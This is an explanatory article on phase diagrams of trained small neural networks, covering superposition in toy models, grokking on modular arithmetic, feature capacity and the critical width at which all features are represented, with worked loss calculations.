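# Phase diagrams over training conditions as explanations of what small neural networks learn

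## What is a phase diagram of a trained network?

A phase diagram of a trained neural network is a map of training conditions, with one region for each kind of network that training produces. Researchers make one by training the same small network hundreds or thousands of times, varying conditions such as the amount of training data, and recording how each run turned out. The name comes from physics, where the best-known phase diagram shows the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or vapour. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) dates the first serious use of such ideas on neural networks to the 1990s. The maps that matter most to interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, are newer. Later work often refers back to two from 2022.

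### Training in brief

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights and adds up the results, passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, and returns an output. One such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers computed between the input and the output form hidden layers. A hidden layer with m numbers has m hidden dimensions, or width m.

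Training sets the weights, which start out random. The experimenter feeds in examples with known answers and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers. An algorithm called an optimizer then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for thousands of steps. The learning rate, η, scales the size of each step. Training is very slow when η is very small, and the loss can increase sharply when η is very large. Weight decay, λ, pulls all weights towards zero at every step, so a weight tends to stay large only if being large lowers the loss.

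Accuracy is the share of examples that the network gets right. Training accuracy is measured on the examples used for training, and test accuracy (many papers write "validation accuracy") on examples that the experimenter held back. The network gets an example right if it gives the correct answer the highest score, but the usual loss for such tasks keeps falling as that score rises further above the others. Training can therefore keep changing the weights after training accuracy has reached 100%, as Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. Because the weights keep changing, the network's behavior can still change late in a run.

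### What a run can turn into

A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. In toy models, the experimenter defines the features as the n coordinates of the input vector. Most features of real data are absent most of the time; few texts mention a dog, for example. Toy models reproduce this by making each feature active with probability p. The feature's sparsity is 1 − p, so a feature with p = 0.05 is zero in nineteen inputs out of twenty.

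A network uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the smallest case, in which a network must compress two features, x₁ and x₂, into a single hidden number h and then restore both. One solution stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, then h = 0.8 and the network correctly returns 0.8 and 0. If only x₂ is active, h is negative and the second output recovers it. But if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the network returns 0.3 and 0, both of which are wrong. This solution works well when the two features are rarely active together. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, overlapping directions count as superposition only if some decoder can still read each feature back to a stated accuracy.

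Memorization is fitting the training examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones. The standard test bed for it is a table of a binary operation, such as addition modulo P, where the network is trained on some of the entries and has to predict the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, tried many such tables with P = 97. On x³ + xy² + y, their networks memorized the training entries but did not learn to predict the rest within the allotted number of steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. High training accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned a rule, because networks can fit even randomly labelled training sets perfectly, which is the starting point of *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026).

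Grokking is generalization that occurs long after a network has fitted its training set. In Power and colleagues' best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half the table used for training, training accuracy was nearly perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy barely rose until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. They chose this run's settings, including the absence of weight decay, to emphasize how late generalization can begin.

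A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. The textbook example in language models is the induction head. If a text contains the word A followed by B, and A appears again, the induction head predicts B. This takes two layers. The first copies into each position the word just before it, and the second finds the position whose copied word is A and outputs the word at that position. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study the copying step by itself in *Phase Transitions in Attention*.

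### From water to networks

The phase diagram of water has temperature on one axis and pressure on the other. Lines divide it into solid, liquid and gas. On a line, the two neighbouring phases are equally favoured, and a small move to either side favours one of them. Because the lines slant, the phase depends on both temperature and pressure. Ice melts at 0 °C under ordinary pressure, for example, but at about −22 °C under 210 megapascals. The line between liquid and gas ends at 374 °C and about 218 atmospheres. Beyond that point, water can pass from liquid to gas without crossing any boundary.

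For networks, training conditions take the place of temperature and pressure. The recipe goes like this:

1. Choose the control parameters, which are the conditions to vary, and lay a grid over their values. Hold everything else fixed.
2. Train one or more networks in every cell of the grid, and stop each run after a set number of steps, the training budget.
3. Measure the order parameter, the quantity that decides which region a run belongs to.
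4. Colour the cell accordingly. A phase boundary is a line where the colour changes.

Elhage and colleagues made a phase diagram of their two-feature model. One axis was the probability p, from 1 down to 0.01, and the other was how heavily the loss weights errors on the second feature relative to the first, from 0.1 to 10. They trained ten networks per point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They computed the order parameter from the weights, which give each feature a direction in the hidden layer. A direction of length near zero means the network dropped the feature, and any overlap with the other direction means superposition. The resulting map has three regions, where the second feature is ignored, in superposition, or alone in its dimension.

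Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, ran a larger sweep on modular arithmetic, with one run for each of 384 configurations. These combined two tasks, three widths, four data fractions (the share of all possible examples used for training), four learning rates and four values of weight decay. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within the limit of 150,000 steps, and Kataria counts all of these as grokked.

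That last choice shows how much of a map depends on definitions. The map in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) has four regions for four ways of learning or failing to learn. Liu and colleagues count a run as grokking only if test accuracy passes 90% at least 1,000 steps after training accuracy does. Some of Kataria's grokked runs had a gap of only 100 steps, so they would not count under that rule. The step budget matters as much. Liu and colleagues consider only the first 100,000 steps, so the famous division run, which had barely begun to generalize by then, would fall in their memorization region.

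Chance also makes the boundaries less certain. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five random starts each, and the time to generalization typically varied by about 8% around its mean. The largest variation, 18%, was near the boundary, where chance can determine whether a run finishes within the budget. When a map has only one run per cell, a boundary is better read as a band than as a line.

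Holding everything else fixed is also harder than it sounds. Tian and colleagues trained networks on half the table for addition modulo 97, a setting where networks normally grok, and changed only which half they used, so that a + b and b + a always fell on the same side of the split. Test accuracy stayed low in repeated runs. This is less surprising given that a random half of the table contains at least one order of about three quarters of all unordered pairs, while the symmetric half contains only half of them, so the network has less to learn from at the same data fraction. Liu and colleagues avoid the issue in their toy model by counting a + b and b + a as one example. Their data fraction therefore measures something different from that of Power and colleagues, and a boundary at 0.4 on one axis need not match a boundary at 0.4 on the other.

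The choice of order parameter deserves the most care. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines an order parameter for networks as a number that is small in one regime and large in the other, and adds that it is most convincing when it is not the metric being explained. Maps of superposition meet this standard because the experimenter looks at the weights. Many maps of grokking fall short because they are coloured by accuracy alone, and two networks with the same accuracy may work differently inside.

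### Jumps, gradual changes and steep curves

In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. *Theories of Matter* (Kadanoff, 2010) describes such a transition as a discontinuous jump in some statistical variable. For example, water's density drops abruptly when it boils. In a continuous transition, the order parameter reaches its new value without a jump, as when a magnet gradually loses its magnetization as it is heated to a critical temperature.

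One picture covers both. Write q for the order parameter, and S(q) for a cost whose lowest point is the value that the system settles on. Changing a control parameter changes the shape of S. Lavie and colleagues, in a primer on the subject for readers who work on networks, take as the simplest continuous case

S(q) = (r/2)q² + (u/4)q⁴, with u > 0,

where r depends on the control parameter. As long as r is positive, the lowest point is at q = 0. When r turns negative, the lowest points move to q = ±√(−r/u), which starts from zero and grows steadily. For a first-order transition they use

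S(q) = (r/2)q² − (w/4)q⁴ + (v/6)q⁶, with w, v > 0.

This curve can have one dip at q = 0 and further dips away from it. As r falls, the outer dips sink. At r = 3w²/(16v) they are level with the central dip, and the lowest point jumps from q = 0 to a distance of √(3w/(4v)) from it. The dip at zero is still there but is no longer the lowest, so a system can stay in it for a while, as water can stay liquid below freezing.

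In toy networks, the quantity being minimized is often just the loss, and its local minima are different ways to arrange the weights. A loss crossing is a point where two arrangements have equal loss. Elhage and colleagues wrote a formula for the loss of each natural arrangement in their two-feature model and found that the curves cross. At the crossing, the lowest achievable loss has a kink and the best weights jump, so the change is first-order.

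Lavie and colleagues found both kinds of transition in a single task. They trained a one-layer network to copy the previous item of a sequence, and used the number of training sequences as the control parameter. With standard attention, the operation that sets how much each position draws on every other, the strength of copying jumped at around 300 sequences. With a simplified linear form, the network's tendency to draw on all positions equally first rose continuously from zero, and then copying took over in a fast but smooth change. Physicists call that second change a crossover, not a transition, although it can look like a transition on a plot of the loss.

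Strictly speaking, none of these networks can have a phase transition. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) explains that true transitions exist only in infinite systems, and that a finite system shows at most a very steep rise. A glass of water has so many molecules that the difference is not noticeable, but the difference can matter in a network with one hidden number. Much of this literature uses "phase change" to mean only that something changed sharply. Elhage and colleagues say they mean a discontinuous change in general, not the technical sense that involves an infinite limit, and *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term for grokking only operationally.

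A stronger test for a transition is whether the change sharpens as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran this test on modular addition, using the modulus P as the system's size. They trained the same transformer for 13 primes and 10 data fractions, with 50 random starts for each combination. Their order parameter measures how much the network's internal activity concentrates in a few directions. The change became steeper with P, and curves for different P crossed near a common data fraction of 0.39, or about 0.42 on a finer grid with larger primes. The variation between random starts also kept growing with P, whereas in a simple crossover it would level off. This is better evidence for a transition than any single steep curve, although the network stayed the same size. The kind of transition remains unresolved. For the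 largest primes, one statistic pointed to a jump, but the runs did not split into the two separate groups expected at a jump.

### Three things to explain

Explaining what a network learned involves several questions, and a phase diagram may not answer all of them. The two-feature network that stores x₁ − x₂ is small enough that we can consider each question separately.

The trained network computes its answer by subtracting, then using ReLU to read off whichever feature is active. The arithmetic above fully explains this computation. In larger networks, the explanation takes the form of a circuit. Such an explanation describes the finished weights and could be correct even if nobody knew how they came about.

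To explain why training produced this mechanism, we have to consider the other mechanisms the network could have learned and identify what in the data, the loss or the optimizer favoured this one. For example, it could have stored x₁ without error and ignored x₂.

In the two-feature model, we can explain why superposition takes over at a particular value of p by using the loss formulas to calculate where the curves cross. Kataria's sweep also has a boundary, near a weight decay of 1.0, but Kataria notes that this is an empirical observation, not derived from first principles. The sweep shows when networks of this type generalize, without requiring anyone to identify the circuit in any of them.

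## Why does superposition appear when features are sparse?

When two features share one dimension, the network makes errors mainly when both are active at once. If each is independently active with probability p, this happens with probability p², whereas dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, which has probability p. As p shrinks, p² shrinks much faster, so sharing eventually produces less error than dropping a feature. The value of p at which this happens depends on the loss function and on what else the network can do with its weights.

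### The toy model

The input x in Elhage and colleagues' model is a list of n features, and each active one takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network stores feature i along the direction Wᵢ, which is column i of the weight matrix W. It reads features back with the same weights, so the squared length ‖Wᵢ‖² sets how strongly feature i reaches its own output, and the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ sets how much of feature j leaks into that output. The biases b are constants learned along with W.

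The loss is squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenter assigns to each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs.

A feature's importance represents how much it helps with a task. For example, a detector for floppy ears matters a lot to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

In one of their first experiments, Elhage and colleagues compressed five features of different importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At a sparsity of 0.8, the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the fifth was still missing. At 0.9, all five formed a pentagon. In a larger model with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features started sharing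 dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only at higher sparsity.

### Feature benefit and interference

The ReLU turns out to be essential, which is easiest to see by removing it. For a purely linear version of the model, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks and write the loss, up to scale, as

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first sum in the loss falls as the network represents more features, and Toy Models of Superposition calls this reduction feature benefit. The second sum is interference, the loss added by leakage between features whose directions are not perpendicular.

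Take two equally important features and one dimension, with weights w₁ and w₂. The loss becomes

(1 − w₁²)² + (1 − w₂²)² + 2w₁²w₂² = 1 + (1 − w₁² − w₂²)².

When a linear model represents two equally important features in one dimension, its loss is at least 1. It can reach that minimum by storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other, or by splitting the dimension between them, but W = [1, −1] gives a loss of 2. More generally, the loss for n equally important features in m dimensions is at least n − m. Sparsity doesn't appear in the loss formula, and in the experiments the well-trained linear model converged to the same solution at every sparsity.

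This result depends on the loss including errors on inactive features. The blog post *alternative models of superposition* describes a toy model whose loss covers only active features. Leakage into an inactive feature then adds nothing to the loss, and the model fits dozens of features into two dimensions without a nonlinearity.

With the usual loss, the ReLU does a similar job. When p is small, almost every input that isn't empty has exactly one active feature. If feature i is active with value 1, the loss is

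Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

If Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative and there is no bias, the ReLU sets the leakage to zero, so antipodal features don't interfere on inputs with one active feature. A negative bias can also remove a small positive leakage, but it weakens feature j's own signal. The remaining error comes from inputs with several active features, which become rare as p falls.

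Shi and colleagues quantify the difference between ReLU and linear readouts for two binary features stored as h = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is active with probability p. A ReLU readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 95% at p = 0.05. The best linear readout recovers exactly half, however sparse the features are. Researchers often fit a linear readout to test whether a layer contains a feature, but here a poor score would wrongly suggest that the feature is missing.

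### Two features in one dimension

Binary features, which are either 0 or 1, make the boundary easy to derive. We give the two features importances 1 and I, and ignore biases for now.

If the network stores the more important feature and always outputs 0 for the other, its output is wrong whenever the other is active, so the expected loss is min(1, I)·p. The antipodal code W = [1, −1] reconstructs the input exactly unless both features are active. In that case h = 0, both outputs are 0, and the loss is 1 + I. This happens with probability p², so the expected loss is (1 + I)p².

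Superposition is cheaper when

p < min(1, I)/(1 + I).

The boundary is at p = 1/2 when the features are equally important and at p ≈ 0.09 when I = 0.1 or I = 10. Unequal importance makes sharing less favorable because dropping the less important feature adds little to the loss, while sharing can cause errors in the more important one.

The formula also depends on what each code is allowed to do. A network with biases needn't output 0 for a feature it has dropped. It can output the feature's mean, p, which reduces the cost from p to p(1 − p). The antipodal code can use biases too, and it can shorten its weights to compensate. For equal importances, these choices move the boundary as follows:

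| What the codes may adjust | Cost of dropping one feature | Cost of the antipodal code | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | p | 2p² | 1/2 |
| Bias for the dropped feature only | p(1 − p) | 2p² | 1/3 |
| Biases in both codes, antipodal weights fixed at ±1 | p(1 − p) | 2p²(1 − p)/(1 − p + p²) | (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.38 |
| Biases in both codes, antipodal weights free to shrink equally | p(1 − p) | 2p²(1 − p)²/((1 − p)² + p²) for p ≤ 1/2 | 1/2 |

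In the last row, the best antipodal code with bias b has squared weights of 1 − b, so that a feature active by itself still comes out as 1. Above p = 1/2, this code ties with dropping a feature rather than losing to it. If the two antipodal weights can also differ in length, the antipodal code does slightly better than dropping even above p = 1/2. The boundary's return to 1/2 is therefore something of a coincidence, and a computed boundary should always be reported with the list of candidate codes.

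The distribution of feature values also matters. In the experiments, active features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If both are active, the antipodal code gets each one wrong by the smaller of the two values, which is often small. Without biases, the expected loss is min(1, I)·p/3 from dropping a feature and (1 + I)p²/6 from sharing, so the boundary between them is at twice the value of p it has for binary features. For I = 0.1, the boundary is at about p = 0.18. For equal importances it reaches p = 1, so dropping a feature never gives a lower loss than sharing.

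### The computed map and the trained one

Elhage and colleagues compared W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1] in this way and coloured each point on a map by whichever had the lowest loss. This map has the same three regions, in the same arrangement, as the trained map of p and importance described earlier. Dropping the second feature and dedicating the dimension to it take up the two sides at high p, and superposition spreads between them as p falls. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research and Tom McGrath of DeepMind each reproduced the maps independently.

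The match is good evidence that the balance of benefit and interference determines where superposition occurs in this model. It is weaker evidence about the kind of transition. Elhage and colleagues call the change first-order because the loss formulas of the fixed codes cross. In a comment published with their paper, McGrath calculated the expected loss for all possible weights in the model without biases, and found that in part of the map the best weights move smoothly from one arrangement to another. McGrath suggests this is why the trained map is blurry near the point where the three regions meet.

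Binary features show how this can happen. Suppose the second feature is less important, and let the code be W = [1, −s], where s can be anything from 0 (dropped) to 1 (antipodal). Without biases, the expected cost is

I·p(1 − p)(1 − s²)² + p²(s² + I),

which is lowest at s² = 1 − p/(2I(1 − p)), as long as this is positive. Within this family, the second feature appears gradually. For I = 0.1 it starts to grow at p = 1/6, well before the two fixed codes cross at p = 1/11. At the crossing itself, the best s² is exactly 1/2, and the cost is about 23% lower than that of either fixed code. The jump in the simple calculation comes from allowing only s = 0 and s = 1. The trained networks do have biases, so this doesn't settle what happens in them, but a crossing between two chosen codes is not enough to show that the optimum jumps.

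McGrath also found a code that Elhage and colleagues hadn't considered. When both features are important and often active, the best W is close to [1/√2, 1/√2]. Each output is then the average of the two features. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime because the outputs no longer show which feature is active. With equal importances and evenly spread values, this code has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. That is always below the p/3 loss from dropping a feature, and it is below the antipodal code's p²/3 when p is above 4/7. The change from this code to the antipodal code does appear to be a jump.

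### Three features in two dimensions

Adding a third feature creates more ways for features to share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues gave two features importance 1 and varied the importance I of the third, "extra" feature. Their computed map compares four possible solutions: the network can drop the extra feature, drop one of the others, have the extra feature share a dimension with one of the others, or have the other two share a dimension and give the extra feature its own.

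For binary features without biases, the losses follow from the calculation above. If I is below 1, the model either drops the extra feature, for a loss of Ip, or puts it in a pair, for a loss of (1 + I)p². These are equal at p = I/(1 + I), the same boundary as before. If I is above 1, the extra feature has its own dimension either way. The model either puts the other two features in one dimension, for a loss of 2p², or drops one of them, for a loss of p, so the boundary stays at p = 1/2 however important the extra feature becomes. A map coloured only by what happens to the extra feature doesn't show this second boundary.

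Elhage and colleagues mention one more solution but leave it out of the calculation. All three features can share the plane, with their directions at 120° to each other. Any two directions have a dot product of −1/2, so a feature that is active by itself comes out exactly right. If two are active, each output is 1/2 where it should be 1. If all three are active, they cancel and every output is 0. With equal importances the expected cost is

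3p²(1 − p)·(1/2) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

This is lower than the pair's 2p² when p is below 1/3. So in the simple binary model with equal importances, the network should drop a feature when p is above 1/2, use a pair when p is between 1/3 and 1/2, and use the triangle when p is below 1/3. The omitted code is the best of the five throughout the sparsest part of that range. If the extra feature has a lower importance I, the regular triangle is best when p is below I/(2 + I), or about 0.05 for I = 0.1. These results are consistent with the claim that sparse features lead to superposition, but a map with a single region for superposition groups together networks that use different mechanisms.

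### The arrangements inside superposition

To tell these mechanisms apart, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. It measures what fraction of a dimension the feature gets. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1. One in an antipodal pair of unit length has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and one in a triangle has D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. A feature that the network has dropped counts as 0.

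They measured this in models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, at many levels of sparsity. One might expect D to fall steadily as the network packs in more features. Instead, the average number of dimensions per represented feature stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity, and individual features clustered at a few values:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D per feature |
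|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The larger network divides its 30 dimensions into small groups perpendicular to each other, and each group holds one of these shapes. This explains why some fractions are missing. For example, five features that form a triangular bipyramid in three dimensions have an average of 3/5, but no feature appears at that value because the shape is a triangle with an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. The triangle's features appear at 2/3 and the pair's at 1/2. Elhage and colleagues compare the arrangements to the different crystal structures of ice, which the usual phase diagram of water shows as one region.

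The shapes are related to the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of how charges that repel each other spread out on a sphere. If every represented feature has length 1 and there are no biases, the feature benefit is constant, and only the interference depends on the features' directions. Minimizing the loss on inputs with one active feature then amounts to spreading points on a sphere, with an unusual rule for how strongly they repel each other.

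In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues tracked how one shape changes into another. With five equally important features in two dimensions and p = 0.05, the best network arranges the feature directions in a regular pentagon. They then changed p for one feature only. The other four directions moved away from that feature as it became more common and toward it as it became rarer. The pentagon deformed smoothly until the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, when the best solution became two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature dropped.

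Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so the loss of each could be plotted on both sides of the change, and the curves cross. This crossing is better evidence for a first-order transition than the two-feature calculation, because the feature directions and lengths were free to adjust.

### Why features get all, part or none of a dimension

A related model explains the clustering at 0 and 1. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives, which is the same quantity as Dᵢ. Each feature can receive between 0 and 1, and the total can't exceed m. At the optimum, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has a fractional share. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small increase would reduce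 the loss by less than that amount, and a full dimension if the last small increase still reduces it by more.

Whether sharing occurs then depends on the returns from giving a feature more capacity. It is better to spread capacity across features if those returns diminish, but if they increase, the best features should get all of it.

Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², using fewer squaring units than features, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The result depends on the kurtosis k, which measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, large values. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, k is the average of xᵢ⁴. Sharing units between features can be optimal only if k is above 3. If each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed around zero, k = 9/(5p), so p must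 be below 0.6.

The boundaries have exact formulas. Let one feature have importance V and the other n − 1 have importance 1. In the range where sharing is possible, the network drops that feature when

V ≤ 2(n − 1)/((k − 3)m + 2(n − 1))

and gives it a full dimension when

V ≥ (k − 1)(n − 1)/((k − 3)(m − 1) + 2(n − 1)).

With six features, three dimensions and p = 0.05, k is 36. The model drops the feature if its importance is below about 0.09, gives it its own dimension above about 2.3, and makes it share dimensions in between. As p rises, the two lines approach each other and meet at k = 3 and V = 1. For denser features, only one line remains, and capacity jumps from 0 to 1 across it. In the sparse part of the map, capacity instead changes continuously from 0 to 1, with a kink at each edge of the shared region.

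The results broadly agree with Elhage and colleagues' map but differ in the details. When Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network with six features and three dimensions, capacity in their own sum-of-squares model rose steadily across the shared region. In Elhage and colleagues' model it stayed close to 1/2 over a large area, presumably because of antipodal pairs. That model also kept a feature in superposition when it was orders of magnitude more important than all the others. This didn't happen in the sum-of-squares model, or in either model with five dimensions. Some details of the map also changed with the nonlinear function. The marginal-benefit account applies to both models, but the location and even the kind of boundary have to be worked out for each one.

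When all features are equally important, the phase diagram doesn't need an importance axis and can show another variable instead. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses this setup to study how the number of features the network represents changes with its width.

### From the toy model to real networks

Elhage and colleagues make the fairly strong claim that their diagram explains why some neurons are monosemantic, responding to a single feature, while others are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated ones. The basic model can't show this because rotating all its hidden directions together leaves its outputs unchanged, so no individual hidden unit has a special meaning. They therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons, keeping the best of 1,000 runs for each setting. Neurons tended to hold one feature each when features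 were common, and several when features were rare. At intermediate frequencies, the same network contained both kinds.

Observations of real networks fit this. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth, and deeper layers plausibly detect rarer features. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues discuss work in which such neurons arise from random starting weights even though the layer has room to give every feature its own dimension.

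Real features also tend to occur together, whereas the main maps are drawn for independent features. Elhage and colleagues tried six features in three pairs, with both members of a pair always active together. When p was below about 0.05, the network stored all six separately, in a hexagon. As p rose, it merged each pair in turn into a single direction, and all three pairs had merged by about p = 0.25. The boundary for independent features doesn't show this merging, so a map that included it would need a separate axis for correlation.

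Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real networks, but are much less sure about the shapes, which they say seem "too elegant to be true". They also see some hope in the sharp boundary, because it implies a region with no superposition. In the toy models they could reach that region by adding a penalty on hidden activity to the loss, but this made reconstruction worse. They see the main open question as whether a large network could be moved there without losing too much performance.

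## What changes when the network or the training set grows?

For two or three features, one can list the possible arrangements and compare their losses. With thousands of features, the list would be far too long, but the interference on each feature comes from many small overlaps, and their total is easier to predict than any one of them. Lihao Guo, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore use this in *Emergent phases of superposition* to calculate how the toy model changes as its hidden layer gets wider.

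### From some features to all of them

Guo and colleagues trained networks with n = 10,000 equally important features. On average, Ē = 50 features were active in each input, so p = Ē/n = 0.005. Active features had values spread evenly between 0 and 2. Every training step used fresh inputs, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorize. They were trained without weight decay.

In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of length around 1 and the other with lengths close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the groups. Wider networks represented more features, and beyond a critical width m* all 10,000 had nearly the same length. Guo and colleagues call the two phases partial and full representation.

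Their order parameter is the fraction r/n, where

r = (Σ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σ‖Wᵢ‖⁴.

If k features have the same length and the rest have length zero, then r = k. In the trained networks, r was larger than m at every width, so both phases involve superposition. When p is this small, adding one more feature opposite an existing one always improves a network with m perpendicular features. The boundary at m* therefore differs from the one in Elhage and colleagues' two-feature map, which marks where superposition begins.

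### Deriving the critical width

If the network drops a feature and outputs its mean instead, the expected squared error is the feature's variance, which for small p is about

U = (4/3)Ē/n ≈ 0.0067.

Here 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. This cost doesn't depend on the width.

If the network represents the feature, the other active features leak into that feature's output. When n unit-length directions share m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them averages at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which is about 1/m when m is much smaller than n. If the network represents all the features, the leaks from about 50 active ones add up to roughly Gaussian noise, often called crosstalk, with variance (4/3)Ē/m.

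The network can filter much of this noise with a negative bias. For each active feature there are about n/Ē = 200 inactive ones whose outputs should be zero, so the bias has to block all but rare, large fluctuations. The best bias is about √(2 ln(n/Ē)) standard deviations of the noise below zero. This also lowers the outputs of active features. Longer feature directions can raise those outputs again, but no single length is right for both weak and strong activations. The error that remains for each feature is about

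C = 2σ²(Ē²/(nm)) ln(n/Ē) ≈ 0.88/m,

where σ² = 1/3 is the variance of the active values.

The two costs are equal at a width of about 132, but this is only half the critical width, because each feature that the network adds also increases the noise for all the others. Suppose it represents a fraction f of the features. Each of them then suffers a noise cost of fC, and the average loss is

L(f) = (1 − f)U + f²C.

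The loss is lowest at f = U/(2C). Since C is inversely proportional to the width, f grows in proportion to m. It reaches 1 when C has fallen to U/2, at

m* = (4σ²/(1 + σ²)) · Ē ln(n/Ē).

For σ² = 1/3, the prefactor is 1, so m* = 50 × ln 200 ≈ 265. The network should represent half of its features at a width of 132.

The formula's dependence on Ē matches the results from trained networks. When Guo and colleagues varied Ē and divided each width by Ē ln(n/Ē), the critical points lined up. For networks with Ē = 50, Guo and colleagues treat representation as full from a width of 350, so the formula's estimate of 265 is about right.

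The factor in front is less reliable. According to the formula, m* rises with σ² and is zero if all active features have the same value, but in the trained networks m* fell as σ² rose. The derivation assumes the bias is small compared with the active values, but at m* the formula for the best bias gives about −1.6, while the average active value is 1. When Guo and colleagues minimized the loss numerically, without assuming a small bias, they got the right trend.

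### Why this change is gradual

In the two-feature calculation, the losses of two fixed codes cross. Here L(f) has a single lowest point, which moves steadily towards f = 1 as the network gets wider. Inserting the best f gives a loss of

U(1 − m/(2m*)) below m*, and Um*/(2m) above it.

At m* both expressions equal U/2 and have the same slope, and only the curvature jumps. The transition is therefore continuous.

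In the partial phase, each feature still has a length near either zero or 1. The fraction r/n can change gradually because 10,000 features can switch from near zero to near 1 almost one at a time. A plot of a single feature's length against width would probably show a jump, so whether the transition looks abrupt depends on the order parameter.

The loss also scales differently below and above m*. Far below m*, dropped features cause most of the loss, which is close to U, grows in proportion to Ē and depends only weakly on width. According to the formula, widening a very narrow network to m* only halves its loss. Above m*, crosstalk causes most of the loss, which halves when the width doubles and grows roughly with the square of Ē.

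Weight decay, like width, affects how many features a network represents. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) set it to 0.1 for weak superposition and to −1.0, which pushes weights to grow, for strong superposition. If weight decay were added as a second axis, the critical width would therefore probably vary along it.

An earlier theory covers only one of the two phases. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) calculated the loss for a very large number of features by assuming that the network treats them all alike. They also built artificial weights that treat all features alike, and these had the same loss as trained networks. The assumption fails in Guo and colleagues' narrow networks because identical features end up in different groups.

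Guo and colleagues also fixed the feature directions at random and trained only one shared length and one shared bias. The loss still followed the same trend with width, so the exact directions matter much less in large networks than in small ones, where features form pentagons and antipodal pairs. This simplified network has no transition, though, because it can't drop some features and keep others.

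The evidence for a phase transition in the strict sense is weaker. Such a transition would require a limit in which Ē and m are both large and n is much larger still. Runs should also differ more from one another near a continuous transition, but across ten random starts, the spread of r/n increased only mildly below m*, and the relative spread of the loss had no peak there. Bi and colleagues tried to locate the critical point precisely for grokking, but Guo and colleagues didn't do so here.

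### Features that are rare or hard to read

Real features aren't all equally common, so Guo and colleagues also made the probability of the i-th feature proportional to i^(−ε), with the average number of active features held fixed. A larger ε raised the critical width and lowered the loss. Dropping a rare feature raises the loss only slightly, so the network adds the rarest ones last and needs more width before it represents everything. Common features get a larger share of the hidden dimensions and have less crosstalk. When ε was 2, lengths varied smoothly from common features to rare ones even in narrow networks, and the features no longer formed two groups. The transition remained well defined only up to an ε of about 1.

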